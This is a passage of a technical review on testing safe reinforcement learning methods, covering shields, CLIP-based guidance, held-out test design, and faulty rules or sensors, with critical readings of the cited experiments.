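On the hard task, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a very low return, compared with 5.2% for plain Lagrangian PPO. This combination suggests that the car hardly drove. CLIP's 143 idle episodes were concentrated in two of the ten seeds, but those two seeds ran only 100 test episodes in total, so at least 43 of the idle episodes came from other seeds.

Idleness could account for about half of the gain. An idle episode has no cost, so it cannot be catastrophic. Leaving idle episodes out of both groups gives catastrophe rates of about 33% without CLIP and 27% with it, which narrows the gap from 12 points to 6. This estimate is rough, because the remaining episodes may not be equally difficult for the two methods. A proper test would compare agents that make the same progress along the road.

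Average return on the hard task rose from −653 to −468, but this is poor evidence that the cars got further rather than just driving more timidly. Across all the driving agents, return and cost had a correlation of −0.995, so the higher return may only reflect the lower cost.

#### Did CLIP give early warning?

Tetteh and Fleming tested this on a different task, driving a race car along a walled track with barriers. They asked whether CLIP's scores were higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a contact than at other times. They measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a random step from before a contact has a higher score than a random step from any other time. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at telling the two apart.

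All 96 estimates were between 0.149 and 0.497, so no score rose before contact. Just counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614. The test didn't cover the driving tasks, where CLIP might conceivably have given some warning.

However, even a perfect danger score could hardly have served as a warning, because the update of λ uses the score's average over a batch of 20,000 steps, which discards the timing. The score's term in the update was also tiny. When Tetteh and Fleming used the records of 189 training runs to recalculate λ without that term, λ never changed by more than 0.0004.

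The main remaining difference between the agents is the bonus. In sample videos from the hard task, the gate was almost fully open, with median values from 0.90 to 0.98, so it did little to separate confident scores from doubtful ones. A bonus given at almost every step looks more like extra reward signal than knowledge of danger. The bonus might also explain some of the idleness, if a parked car received about as much of it as a moving one.

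Giving the same bonuses at shuffled steps would test whether the knowledge caused the gain, but the study has no such control. Its closest test compared three sets of descriptions, which gave catastrophe rates of 19.4%, 22.2% and 20.4% on the hard task. The set with the 22.2% rate was as vague as "the car is driving safely". The wording evidently mattered little, but the content may have mattered, because all three sets described safe and unsafe driving correctly.

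#### Ablations and a misleading baseline

The ablations, also on the race track, were inconclusive. Removing the gate raised the average training cost from 30.5 to 40.2, but the cost fell for one of the three seeds (p = 0.30). Removing the danger score from the update of λ changed the cost from 40.2 to 40.7 (p = 0.50). With three seeds per version, the smallest p-value this test can give is 0.05.

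The race track results also show how a poorly matched baseline can reverse a result. Of the CLIP agents' episodes, 8.0% were catastrophic. That looks much safer than the 18.3% for one Lagrangian baseline, which had fewer policy updates per batch and a different starting value for λ, but more dangerous than the 2.5% for another, whose settings matched those of the CLIP agents. Neither comparison is strong evidence about safe driving, because in 1,000 test episodes no agent completed even the first of the track's seven stages. Across six methods, the correlation between average cost and distance travelled was 0.978.

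The methods also used different amounts of compute. All the driving agents trained for a million steps, but producing and scoring the images made training with CLIP take 24% to 34% longer. The baseline could have trained for more steps in that time.

### Separating the shield from the policy

A shield can reduce harm in two ways. It blocks dangerous moves during the test, and it may have changed what the policy learned during training. Researchers can separate these effects by training one agent with the shield and one without it, then testing each with the shield on and off.

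The following numbers are invented. They are violations per 1,000 trips by the delivery agent, with the share of parcels delivered, and they are true rates, so luck plays no part:

| | Shield off in the test | Shield on in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the shield | 40 violations, 90% delivered | 6 violations, 70% delivered |
| Trained with the shield | 90 violations, 84% delivered | 4 violations, 91% delivered |

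Many studies compare only an agent that always has the shield with one that never does, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does in its training curves. Here, that comparison would show a fall from 40 violations to 4. But switching the shield on for the standard agent after training reduces its violations from 40 to 6, so blocking moves during the test accounts for 34 of the 36 violations avoided. The agent that trained with the shield has come to rely on it, and causes more than twice as much harm as the standard agent when the shield is off for both.

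Training with the shield does improve deliveries. The standard agent keeps choosing streets that the shield then blocks, while the agent trained with the shield has learned permitted routes. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem, in which shields added only at deployment keep the robot safe but may worsen its performance and can make it oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

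If the agent trained with the shield had only 10 violations with the shield off, that would be evidence that its policy had learned to avoid most violations itself.

### Two-player Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of comparison on a computer game. Two snakes race to eat apples of their own colour, and a snake loses if it runs into its own body or the other snake's. At each crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision in the next few moves and blocks the corridors that are too dangerous.

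The first experiment used a simple learning agent whose only information was its distance to the next apple. After training, each version played 100 games with the shield on. The agent trained with the shield won 96, and the one trained without it won 54. Both had the shield during these games, so something about training with it must have caused the gap, rather than its blocking during the test.

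The shielded agent may have done better because it had more practice. The shield prevents early losses, so games with it last longer. Suppose a game lasts 200 steps with the shield and 50 without it. After 1,000 games, the shielded agent has had 200,000 steps of experience and the other only 50,000. In their later experiments, Könighofer and colleagues plotted results against training steps because, they explained, using episodes (games) would favour the shielded agents. They had used episodes for the simple agent, however, so extra practice could account for part of its 96 wins.

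The later experiments used agents with neural networks, trained for 270,000 steps each. One of these agents had a reward that encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent. Könighofer and colleagues trained it in four ways and tested each version for 1,000 games with the shield off and 1,000 with it on. "Penalty" means that the agent also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked:

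| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agent trained without a shield won most often and had the fewest collisions when the shield was off during testing. With the shield on, no agent lost because of a collision, and the four agents' results were so close that luck could explain the differences. The large advantage of shielded training in the first experiment did not reappear, but the agent, the map and the rewards had all changed, so it isn't clear why.

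#### Why shielded training can leave a policy unsafe

An unshielded snake loses the game and 100 points each time it collides. A shielded snake has no such reason to avoid unsafe moves unless it is penalized when the shield blocks them. Alshiekh and colleagues warned about this problem with shields that replace unsafe moves.

Zabounidis and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in Craftax. An agent trained with a mask had a return of 45.6 with the mask on and −0.9 with it removed. Its network represented states where an action was possible much like states where it wasn't, because nothing in training had required it to tell them apart. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were possible, and the agent used those predictions as its mask, the return was 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask. Most of the masked actions were useless rather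 than dangerous, so the result concerns reliance on a mask more than safety.

He, León and Belardinelli suggest something similar about states. They compared their agent's predictions of future images with those of an agent whose shield had kept it out of every unsafe state. The second agent's predictions looked less accurate, possibly because it had never been in such states.

Penalising the agent for blocked moves should teach it to avoid them, and in Snake this did help. For agents trained under the strict shield and tested without it, wins rose from 698 to 776, still well below 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. The shield blocks a move that might lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent loses points when nothing around it looks dangerous. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, and the cause is easier to learn then.

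### If the shield stays on

But developers don't have to remove the shield after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes both discarding the shield once the policy is trained and keeping it as a monitor during use. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) evaluates its agents only with the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an ideal filter, which blocks no more than it must, does not lower the best performance an agent can eventually reach. It recommends training and deploying with the same filter. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on.

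This is a good reply if the claim is about the whole system, policy and shield together, because a poor result with the shield off then doesn't count against the system's safety in normal use. But if the shield is available during use, a standard agent can have it too, so testing whether shielded training makes the system better requires comparing two agents that both run with the shield. In the second Snake experiment, that comparison is 906 wins against 913, which shows no benefit from training with the strict shield. The remaining argument for training with it is that it prevents harm during training.

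Calling a shield "always on" also assumes that its hardware and software are fast and reliable enough. The Snake shield does its calculations during play, and looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case measured. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee that it will finish before the agent has to choose, so they recommend it only for tasks in which the agent can safely wait. A delivery agent in moving traffic may not be able to wait safely, and if the shield is late or has crashed, the policy runs without it.

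How much that matters depends on how often the shield is off. With the invented numbers for the delivery agent, the agent trained without the shield would be safer only if the shield were off on more than about 4% of trips.

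## Does the gain hold outside the task it was tuned on?

Even if a guided agent's rules make it safer than a well-tuned baseline on the map where its designers developed it, the advantage may shrink or disappear on another map. Designers make dozens of choices while they watch an agent learn, and any of these may suit the original map without making the agent safer elsewhere.

Development tasks are the ones designers use while they write rules and choose settings. A held-out task is one that nobody used for either purpose.

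### How tuning to one task gets in

Designers often write rules after watching an agent fail. Suppose the delivery agent keeps hitting pedestrians at the corner of Mill Lane, where a hedge hides them. A designer could forbid the turn into Mill Lane, or forbid turning into any street whose first cell the sensors cannot see. Both rules stop the collisions on this map, but only the second would apply in another town. *LogiCity* builds its whole simulator from general rules like the second one. In one example, any car must stop when it is close to any ambulance.

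Searching the rules for place names and coordinates is a quick first check, but it misses numbers tuned to the development map. The rule "Stay three cells away from a school gate" names no place, yet the designer may have chosen three because four would have blocked the only route on that map.

Settings can also fit one task. Yang and colleagues chose their safety weight separately for each game, and Ascari and colleagues used a different critic network on each map. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, provide an example of a setting that fails on a harder version of the same task. Their benchmark has six tasks built on the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. In one task the agent collects health items and avoids poison. They trained separate agents on each level:

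| Agent | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost subtracted from reward | 28.2 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 36.4 | 5.3 | 28.8 | 5.7 |

Subtracting the cost from the reward produced a reasonable agent on level 1 but one that did almost nothing on level 2. A designer who had seen only level 1 would have had little warning of this failure. The Lagrangian agent, which adjusts its own penalty, still worked on level 2.

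The choice of cost limit can also favour one method, because the best Lagrangian variant on a task can change with the limit. Researchers who try several limits and report only the one where their agent leads have tuned the comparison in its favour, even if they left the agent unchanged.

Choosing the benchmarks after seeing the results has the same effect. Suppose guidance makes no difference on any of 20 tasks, and chance moves each measured gain by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation). The five tasks with the largest measured gains will show an average gain of about 3.6 points. In the driving study that used the image model CLIP, catastrophic episodes became rarer on the hard task but more common on the easy one, so a paper that reported only the hard task would have shown only the improvement.

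### A held-out test, step by step

To prevent this, researchers have to make these choices before they see any results on the test tasks. For the delivery agent, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Publish the plan.** State the main comparison, the measure of harm, the minimum delivery rate, the number of held-out tasks and how the test builders will choose them. Put a dated copy where the researchers cannot change it.
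2. **Separate the people.** One group writes the rules and sees only the development maps. Another group builds the test. It receives a description of the job and a list of harms to count, but not the rules.
3. **Develop as usual.** The rule writers may watch failures, add rules and change thresholds, within a tuning budget equal to the baseline's.
4. **Freeze everything.** This includes the rules, the shield's threshold, the network settings and the baseline's settings. If a value has to differ between tasks, freeze the procedure for choosing it.
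5. **Change one thing at a time.** Test on new maps with familiar hazards, then on familiar maps with new hazards such as cyclists, then with new dynamics such as a slippery road. Combine the changes last.
6. **Vary the cost limit.** Use at least one strict and one lenient limit, and report both.
7. **Edit a rule and test without retraining.** For example, close a street to the agent and measure deliveries and violations straight away, as Khandelwal and colleagues propose for editable knowledge graphs.
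8. **Run the held-out test once.** Report every task, including those where the guided agent did worse.

The baseline must also receive the edit from step 7, in whatever form it can use. A standard agent that takes the rule's verdicts as inputs can receive the new verdicts. A Lagrangian agent that receives the rule only as a training cost can't use the edit until it is retrained, and the test should count this as a disadvantage.

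Testing agents on dynamics they didn't train on is easiest in a simulator that can reproduce a disturbance exactly, so that both agents face the same one. Yuan, Hall and colleagues' *safe-control-gym* (2021) does this for small robotics tasks. Users can disturb the robot's control inputs, measurements or inertial properties, and repeat the disturbance for every method.

#### Freeze the policy, or only the recipe?

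Researchers who freeze the rules and settings still have to decide whether to freeze the policy too. Running the trained agent on a new map with no further learning tests whether that agent can cope with an unfamiliar town, while training a new agent there with the same rules and settings tests whether the training method works without adjustment.

The two tests can give different results, because a policy that has memorised one route fails the first, yet the method used to train it may easily pass the second. A company needs the first test if it ships one network to 50 towns, and the second if it trains a new network for each town. If that training happens on real streets, the company must also count the harm done during it.

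#### When held-out tasks aren't held out

A split between development and test tasks can fail unnoticed. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the driving study, the training pool contained 10,000 scenarios, numbered 0 to 9,999. The evaluation requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049, but the software divided each number by the pool size and used the remainder, so it loaded training scenarios 0 to 49. The paper reports this problem and calls its driving results in-distribution, meaning they do not measure transfer. Comparing the loaded maps instead of the scenario numbers would catch this kind of error.

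Even new test maps may come from the same generator as the training maps. The driving study used the simulator MetaDrive, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MetaDrive*. It joins standard pieces such as curves, intersections and roundabouts into an unlimited number of roads. They found that agents trained on more numerous and varied scenarios drove better on unseen ones. But all the generated roads share the same pieces and the same hand-written traffic rules. *TrafficGen* (2022) tested agents trained on such roads in scenarios from real traffic and called their success rate "awful". The paper promotes a rival way to generate traffic and measures success instead of harm, but its result is a good reason to include at least one set of test maps from another source.

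### How much of the gain carries over?

Suppose the delivery agents have these violation rates, at the same delivery rate throughout:

| | Baseline | Guided agent | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Held-out tasks | 12% | 9% | 3 points |

The share of the gain that carries over is

carry-over = held-out gain / development gain = 3 / 8 = 37.5%

The guided agent is still safer than the baseline in new towns, but it has lost most of its advantage. Its violation rate rose by 7 points on these held-out tasks, while the baseline's rose by 2. So the new towns were slightly harder for both agents, and the guided agent's design was much more closely fitted to the old towns than the baseline's was.

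Changing one thing at a time helps explain why a gain disappears. If it disappears on new maps with familiar hazards, the rules or settings were probably tuned to the old maps. If it holds on new maps and disappears only when cyclists are added, the rules are more likely to be incomplete than tuned to the old maps.

Carry-over in percentage points can mislead when the held-out tasks are much safer or more dangerous than the development tasks. In quiet towns, guidance might reduce violations from 3% to 1%. That 2-point gain is only 25% of the 8-point gain on the development tasks, even though guidance prevents two-thirds of the violations. For the agents in the table, the relative reduction fell from 80% on the development tasks to 25% on the held-out ones. A study should report all four violation rates, so that readers can calculate either figure.

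The estimate of 37.5% is also imprecise. With 1,000 independent episodes for each agent on each set of tasks, its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 72%. More episodes would narrow the interval, but only for the towns in the test. If the true gain varies between towns with an average of 3 points and a standard deviation of 6, detecting that average with 80% power takes about 32 held-out towns, however many episodes the agents run in each. Testing on three extra towns, which is more than most shielding papers do, could easily give the wrong answer.

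### A gridworld before and after a new danger appears

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, changed the hazards partway through an experiment. Their agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid of rooms and receives each state as a sentence, such as "You are in room (1, 2)". One room is dangerous at first, and a second becomes dangerous after 100 rounds of training, as if a fire had spread.

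They compared three agents. The first had no safety constraint. The second had a hand-coded constraint, which gave a violation probability of 0.99 to any move into a dangerous room and 0.01 to every other move. The third learned its constraint from examples of safe and unsafe routes. Both constraints acted as a penalty: training subtracted half of the violation probability from the reward at each step. Each figure is an average over ten trials:

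| Agent | Safe arrivals, before | Safe arrivals, after | Violations per episode, before | Violations per episode, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16.1% | 18.9% | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| Hand-coded constraint | 21.4% | 21.2% | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Learned constraint | 20.5% | 23.1% | 0.83 | 1.52 |

The learned constraint prevented 0.92 violations per episode before the change and 1.07 after it, compared with no constraint. By the formula above, 115% of the gain carried over. But the second dangerous room raised the number of violations for all three agents, and the relative reduction fell from 53% to 41%.

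The learned constraint also had fewer violations than the hand-coded one, but the difference could easily be luck. It was 0.34 violations per episode after the change, with a standard error of about 0.36. The hand-coded constraint was correct, so a shield that enforced it would have prevented every violation. The hand-coded constraint did poorly because it was applied as a mild penalty to an agent that had barely learned the task. The goal is eight moves from the start, but each agent reached it safely within 50 moves in less than a quarter of episodes.

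Chua and colleagues also tried a version based on DistilBERT, a small language model. With the learned constraint, it had no violations before or after the change, which the paper presents as a main result. But it reached the goal in only 20% of episodes, and the spread across trials is consistent with two trials that always succeeded and eight that never did. With the hand-coded constraint, the same model was a better agent for most purposes, succeeding in 90% of episodes with 0.08 violations per episode before the change and 0.04 after it.

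These figures don't show how well a constraint works against a new hazard once it is no longer updated, because both constraints were updated with the new danger after the change and the agents kept training. In the simpler version of the agent, the learned constraint is a table with one entry for each move in each room. Without new examples, the entries for moves into the burning room would not have changed. A rule that forbids entering any room on fire would have covered the new room immediately, if the agent could sense fire. To test that difference, Chua and colleagues would have had to stop updating both constraints before the fire spread.

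### Safe learning on unseen tasks

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) follows more of the protocol. Its agents have no written rules, but the same test design would work for a knowledge-guided agent.

In-context reinforcement learning uses a network whose weights stay fixed during the test. The network adapts its behaviour using the record of its earlier attempts at a task. It learns to do this beforehand by imitating a teacher program that explores new tasks within a safety budget, which limits the penalties for unsafe behaviour in each episode.

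The baseline, Safe AD, is such a network. The method that Kwon and colleagues propose, A-Lag, adds a component that predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and then reweights the policy:

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · e^(−λĉ(a))

With λ = 2, an action with a predicted cost of 1 keeps about 14% of its weight relative to an action with no predicted cost. The formula resembles the probabilistic logic shield's but uses a learned prediction instead of the rules. λ starts at zero on each new task and adjusts after every episode, as it does when a Lagrangian agent is trained.

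The test used five environments. In a grid world (DarkRoom) and two navigation environments (PointGoal and CarGoal), the goals and hazards were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the test. In the other two, simulated robots (HalfCheetah and Ant) ran under a hidden speed limit, and the test used limits that had not occurred in training. Each environment had 30 or 32 test tasks, and each task had 15 trials with randomly chosen budgets.

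Kwon and colleagues also fixed their settings without looking at the test tasks. For each environment, they set the maximum λ to the largest tested value up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of its return on the training tasks. They chose the step size for λ in DarkRoom and reused it in the other four environments.

| Environment | Return, Safe AD | Return, A-Lag | Cost, Safe AD | Cost, A-Lag | Episodes over budget, Safe AD | Episodes over budget, A-Lag |
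|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments. Kwon and colleagues resampled the test tasks 10,000 times to find out whether this depended on which tasks they had drawn. The 95% interval for the difference in cost excluded zero in DarkRoom, CarGoal and Ant, but not in PointGoal or HalfCheetah.

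These intervals come from resampling only the tasks, so they leave out the variation between the three seeds per method. That variation could matter in Ant. A-Lag's cost there was 3.54 with λ held at zero, which turns the reweighting off, and 4.08 with the reweighting on. The reweighting therefore raised the cost, so A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD must have another source. Both policies learned from the same data with the same objective, so luck in training is a plausible one.

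In DarkRoom and CarGoal, the reweighting itself lowered the cost with all three seeds, but A-Lag's return was 6% to 7% lower than Safe AD's. A-Lag did not have both fewer episodes over budget and a higher return in any environment, so the results do not establish a safety gain at equal task success.

The advantage also depended on the training data. Kwon and colleagues repeated the comparison with five mixtures of strong and weak teachers in each environment, using half as much data. A-Lag had a lower cost than Safe AD in 16 of the 25 combinations, but in Ant with only weak teachers, its cost was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD.

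The test tasks had layouts and speed limits that were not used in training, but the same kinds of hazard. The comparison with Safe AD also covers only the test tasks. To measure how much of the gain carries over from the training tasks, Kwon and colleagues would need to run the same comparison on those tasks too.

### Where to run such a test

A simulator for testing guided agents should let researchers state rules about its objects and hold out whole groups of scenarios. Existing simulators usually do one of these better than the other.

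*LogiCity* comes closest on rules. Users write the concepts, the rules and the list of road users in separate configuration files, so they can change one without changing the others. For example, a study can train an agent on two mixes of traffic, ambulances with pedestrians and police cars with pedestrians, and then test it on ambulances with police cars under the same rules. But users cannot write rules about time, such as "wait until the ambulance has passed", and nothing in the simulation happens by chance. The rules also cannot conflict or lead to a deadlock.

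*LogiCity* reports such a test with four sets of rules of increasing difficulty. An episode counts as a success if the agent reaches its goal in time without breaking a rule. The learning agents did not receive the rules and had to infer them from penalties. One was a DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Another, NLM-DQN, used a network designed to learn logical relations between any number of objects. These are the success rates with unfamiliar mixes of road users:

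| Rules | Controller with the rules | NLM-DQN | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 53% | 35% | 33% |
| Medium | 100% | 47% | 42% | 9% |
| Hard | 100% | 29% | 9% | 2% |
| Expert | 100% | 15% | 7% | 12% |

All the agents did worse among unfamiliar road users, but the drop was smaller for the agents with logical networks. The controller that had the rules never failed, but this is less impressive than it looks because the simulator uses the same rules to decide what counts as a violation. The experiment also didn't include the most relevant agent, one that is given the rules and learns the rest.

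The other simulators offer more variety but fewer ways to express rules. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the older Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Kwon and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits for their running robots. According to the *HASARD* paper, Safety-Gymnasium's moving hazards follow fixed paths, so an agent could learn the path instead of learning to avoid the hazard. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lets users combine robots, movement tasks and eight types of constraint. It also runs every safety method on the same underlying learning algorithm, which makes comparisons fairer.

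| Simulator | How users express safety | What they can hold out | Main limitation for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LogiCity* | Editable logical rules | Mixes of road users, rules | No rules about time, no chance events |
| MetaDrive | Costs for collisions | Roads, traffic, vehicle properties, real scenarios | Logical rules need a separate program |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Costs for hazards and speeding | Layouts, speed limits | Hazards stand still or follow fixed paths |
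| *HASARD* | One cost per task, with an adjustable limit | Levels with new hazards | Game physics, no ready-made transfer test |
| *GUARD* | Eight types of constraint | Robots, tasks, constraint types | Covers robot movement only |

*HASARD* would suit a test on new hazards. In a task where the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone, the third level adds acid pits and worthless decoys. Researchers could write rules for the first two levels and test them unchanged on the third. The game engine can also label every pixel with the object it belongs to. The rules could use these labels directly, so image recognition errors wouldn't affect the comparison.

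No simulator in the table covers everything, so a convincing study would probably need two. Researchers could develop the rules in *LogiCity*, then test them in MetaDrive on roads from another generator, changing only the grounding that connects the rules to the simulator's sensors.

### Is it fair to ask this of safety knowledge?

Safety knowledge may seem inherently specific to its domain. A rule about pedestrians is useless in a chemical plant, but that doesn't make it a bad rule. If so, a guided agent that loses its advantage on another task is just working outside the domain its knowledge covers.

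The objection is right about distant domains, but it doesn't excuse a study from holding anything out. The held-out tasks should cover whatever the claim covers:

- **"This robot is safer on its usual route."** The test needs new days on that route, with different pedestrians, weather and roadworks. Rules that name Mill Lane are perfectly acceptable.
- **"These rules make delivery robots safer in towns."** The test needs other towns.
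- **"Knowledge-guided learning is safer than standard learning."** The test needs other domains, with new rules for each.

The last claim requires the method of producing and using rules to carry over to new domains, but not the rules themselves. Researchers could test this by giving experts in each new domain a fixed number of hours to write rules, and giving another team the same number of hours to tune a standard agent. If the guided agents were safer in most domains, it would not matter that their rules were specific to each one. A single success in a domain where the method's inventors spent months on the rules supports a much narrower claim.

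The written rule may be the part of a guided agent that carries over best to other tasks in the same domain. The pedestrian rule of Ascari and colleagues works on any grid with the same sensors, but their policy and critic also receive the agent's coordinates and whether it is school time. The critic may learn that driving up from a particular cell is dangerous, but on another map the same coordinates could be a quiet side street. The critic would have to be retrained there, so the near-total reduction in violations that came with pretraining applies only to the map used for pretraining. A critic that received the surrounding streets instead of coordinates might carry over. Testing this would require running it on new maps with its weights frozen.

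## What happens when the knowledge is wrong or incomplete?

A knowledge-guided agent that loses its advantage in a new town may be following rules that don't fit that town. Its knowledge can also be faulty in the town its designers wrote it for.

### Four faults

The delivery agent's knowledge could fail in these ways:

- **A missing rule.** The rules mention pedestrians but not dogs, so the shield allows a move into a dog's cell.
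- **A false rule.** One rule closes every street with a bus stop, though most of them are harmless. Another treats "stop" as safe on ice.
- **A wrong model of how the world moves.** The shield assumes that pedestrians cover at most one cell per step, but a running child covers two.
- **Bad grounding.** The camera misses a person in dark clothing, or reports a statue as a pedestrian.

| Fault | When it causes harm | When it causes needless caution | Measure that shows it |
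|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The rules list what is forbidden | The rules list what is allowed | Harm recorded independently of the rules |
| False rule | It permits something dangerous | It forbids something safe | Harm after actions the rules rate as safe, and blocked actions that would have done no harm |
| Wrong model | It underestimates a risk | It overestimates a risk | Predicted risk compared with how often harm follows |
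| Bad grounding | The sensors miss a hazard | The sensors report a hazard that isn't there | Misses and false alarms, counted separately against the simulator's own record |

Researchers can use a simulator to find out when the shield blocks safe actions. Each time it blocks an action, they copy the state, carry out the action in the copy and record whether harm follows. They have to repeat this many times for each state, because an unsafe action may cause no harm in a single run.

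#### How much harm can the rules prevent?

Suppose the rules cover 80% of the harm that an unguided agent would cause, and the sensors detect the hazard in 95% of those cases. Even if the logic is flawless and the shield always finds a safe alternative, the share of harm it prevents is

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Of the remaining 24%, 20 points are harms that no rule covers and 4 points are harms that the rules cover but the sensors miss. Perfect sensors would raise the total only to 80%, while extending the rules to 90% of harms would raise it to 85.5%. Proving that the shield enforces its rules would not change these figures.

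The 95% has to apply to whole incidents, not to single readings. An agent approaching a pedestrian gets several readings, which helps if the errors are independent, but a camera that misses dark clothing in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The calculation also assumes that the harm the shield doesn't cover stays the same, which is false if the shield steers the agent from busy streets into a park full of dogs.

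If each of the four sensors around the agent reports a pedestrian in an empty cell 5% of the time, independently of the others, false alarms make the shield block at least one safe move on about 19% of steps (1 − 0.95⁴).

### Sensors that are sometimes wrong

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested probabilistic logic shields with both perfect and imperfect sensors. The imperfect sensors were neural networks that detected fire, ghosts or grass in the game's images. Their accuracy was above 99% on 100 validation images.

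Each network outputs a probability, such as 0.4 for fire in the cell above. A shield that only accepts or rejects actions needs a yes-or-no input, so it rounds 0.4 down to "no fire". The probabilistic logic shield uses the 0.4 directly and gives a move into that cell a 0.6 probability of being safe.

With the imperfect sensors, the probabilistic logic agent had 51.3% fewer violations than PPO and 24.5% fewer than the agent with the rejecting shield. These figures are close to the 50.2% and 25.7% for perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the readings harms safety, but their results give little support for this. These are the average violation scores over all six versions of the games, on a scale where lower is better:

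| Shield | Perfect sensors | Imperfect sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic logic | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Neither shield did worse with imperfect sensors. The sensor errors were evidently too rare to be a demanding test of bad grounding, and the rejecting shield's disadvantage must come mostly from something other than rounding.

The wrong model in the racing game, which ignored the car's momentum, did more damage. Yang and colleagues also tried a version of the rejecting shield that accepts any action, safe or not, with probability ε. Of the eight values of ε they tried with imperfect sensors, 0.5 gave the fewest violations on both tracks, with scores of 0.47 and 0.45, compared with 0.82 and 0.51 for a shield that always applied its rules. Ignoring this shield half the time therefore seems to have made the car safer, although luck probably played a part. On the second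 track, the score was 0.95 at ε = 0.2 and 0.45 at ε = 0.5, and such jumps suggest that five seeds were too few.

A shield can also account for sensor errors explicitly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* combines a shield designed for an agent with perfect perception with conformal prediction. This statistical method replaces a single best guess about the state with a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The resulting guarantee applies only to single decisions, so the paper measures the agent's overall safety separately, using confusion matrices to describe the perception errors. These matrices record how often the system reports one state when another is true.

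#### Learning what the symbols mean

Yang and colleagues trained their sensors separately in advance. This takes a lot of work when rules use many symbols, because someone has to label each symbol in each image. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the symbols through the rules instead. Experts write the rules, and the system learns the predicates, which are the properties and relations that the rules mention, such as "is holding" or "is close to".

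A ready-made detector finds the objects in a photograph, and a small network assigns a probability to each statement about them. If the network gives 0.9 to "the robot is holding scissors" and 0.8 to "the scissors are close to a person", the program multiplies these to get 0.72 for the dangerous combination. The training label may record only whether the scene broke the rule. Because every step of the calculation is differentiable, training can trace an error back to the network and correct its probabilities.

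On photographs of a real robot with seven kinds of hazard, the method classified 92% of scenes correctly. Two vision-language models that had the rules in their prompts classified 55% and 48% correctly. The method also used facts about objects, for example that holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe but holding a towel there is safe. It classified every test scene of both kinds correctly. One of the vision-language models, Qwen3.5, identified none of the unsafe scenes without the rules and 36% with them.

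No robot acted on these judgements, so the experiments don't show that a robot would cause less harm. Accuracy counts missed dangers and false alarms together, so the 8% of errors could be mostly one or the other. The tests of individual predicates used only five images each. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a violation if a rule or an object's property is missing, and that it has no information about an object the detector fails to find. The method also works from still images, so it cannot detect whether a cup is about to fall.

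### Learning the model while acting

Even with perfect sensors, designers rarely know how often a robot will slip or where a pedestrian will go next. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, estimates the probabilities of such events during training. The designer still has to supply the states and the possible results of each action.

1. As the agent explores, a program counts how often each action leads to each result.
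2. After every 1,000 episodes, the program turns the counts into a range for each probability. More data gives a narrower range.
3. It builds a new shield from these ranges, and the agent continues training with it.

The ranges matter because a single estimate can be badly wrong. If an action has done no harm in 20 tries, the measured risk is zero, but the true risk could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that shields built from single estimates can violate safety for this reason.

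Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield treats the risk as 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield treats it as 10% and allows the action. The adaptive method is robust by default, so it is usually cautious when it has little data.

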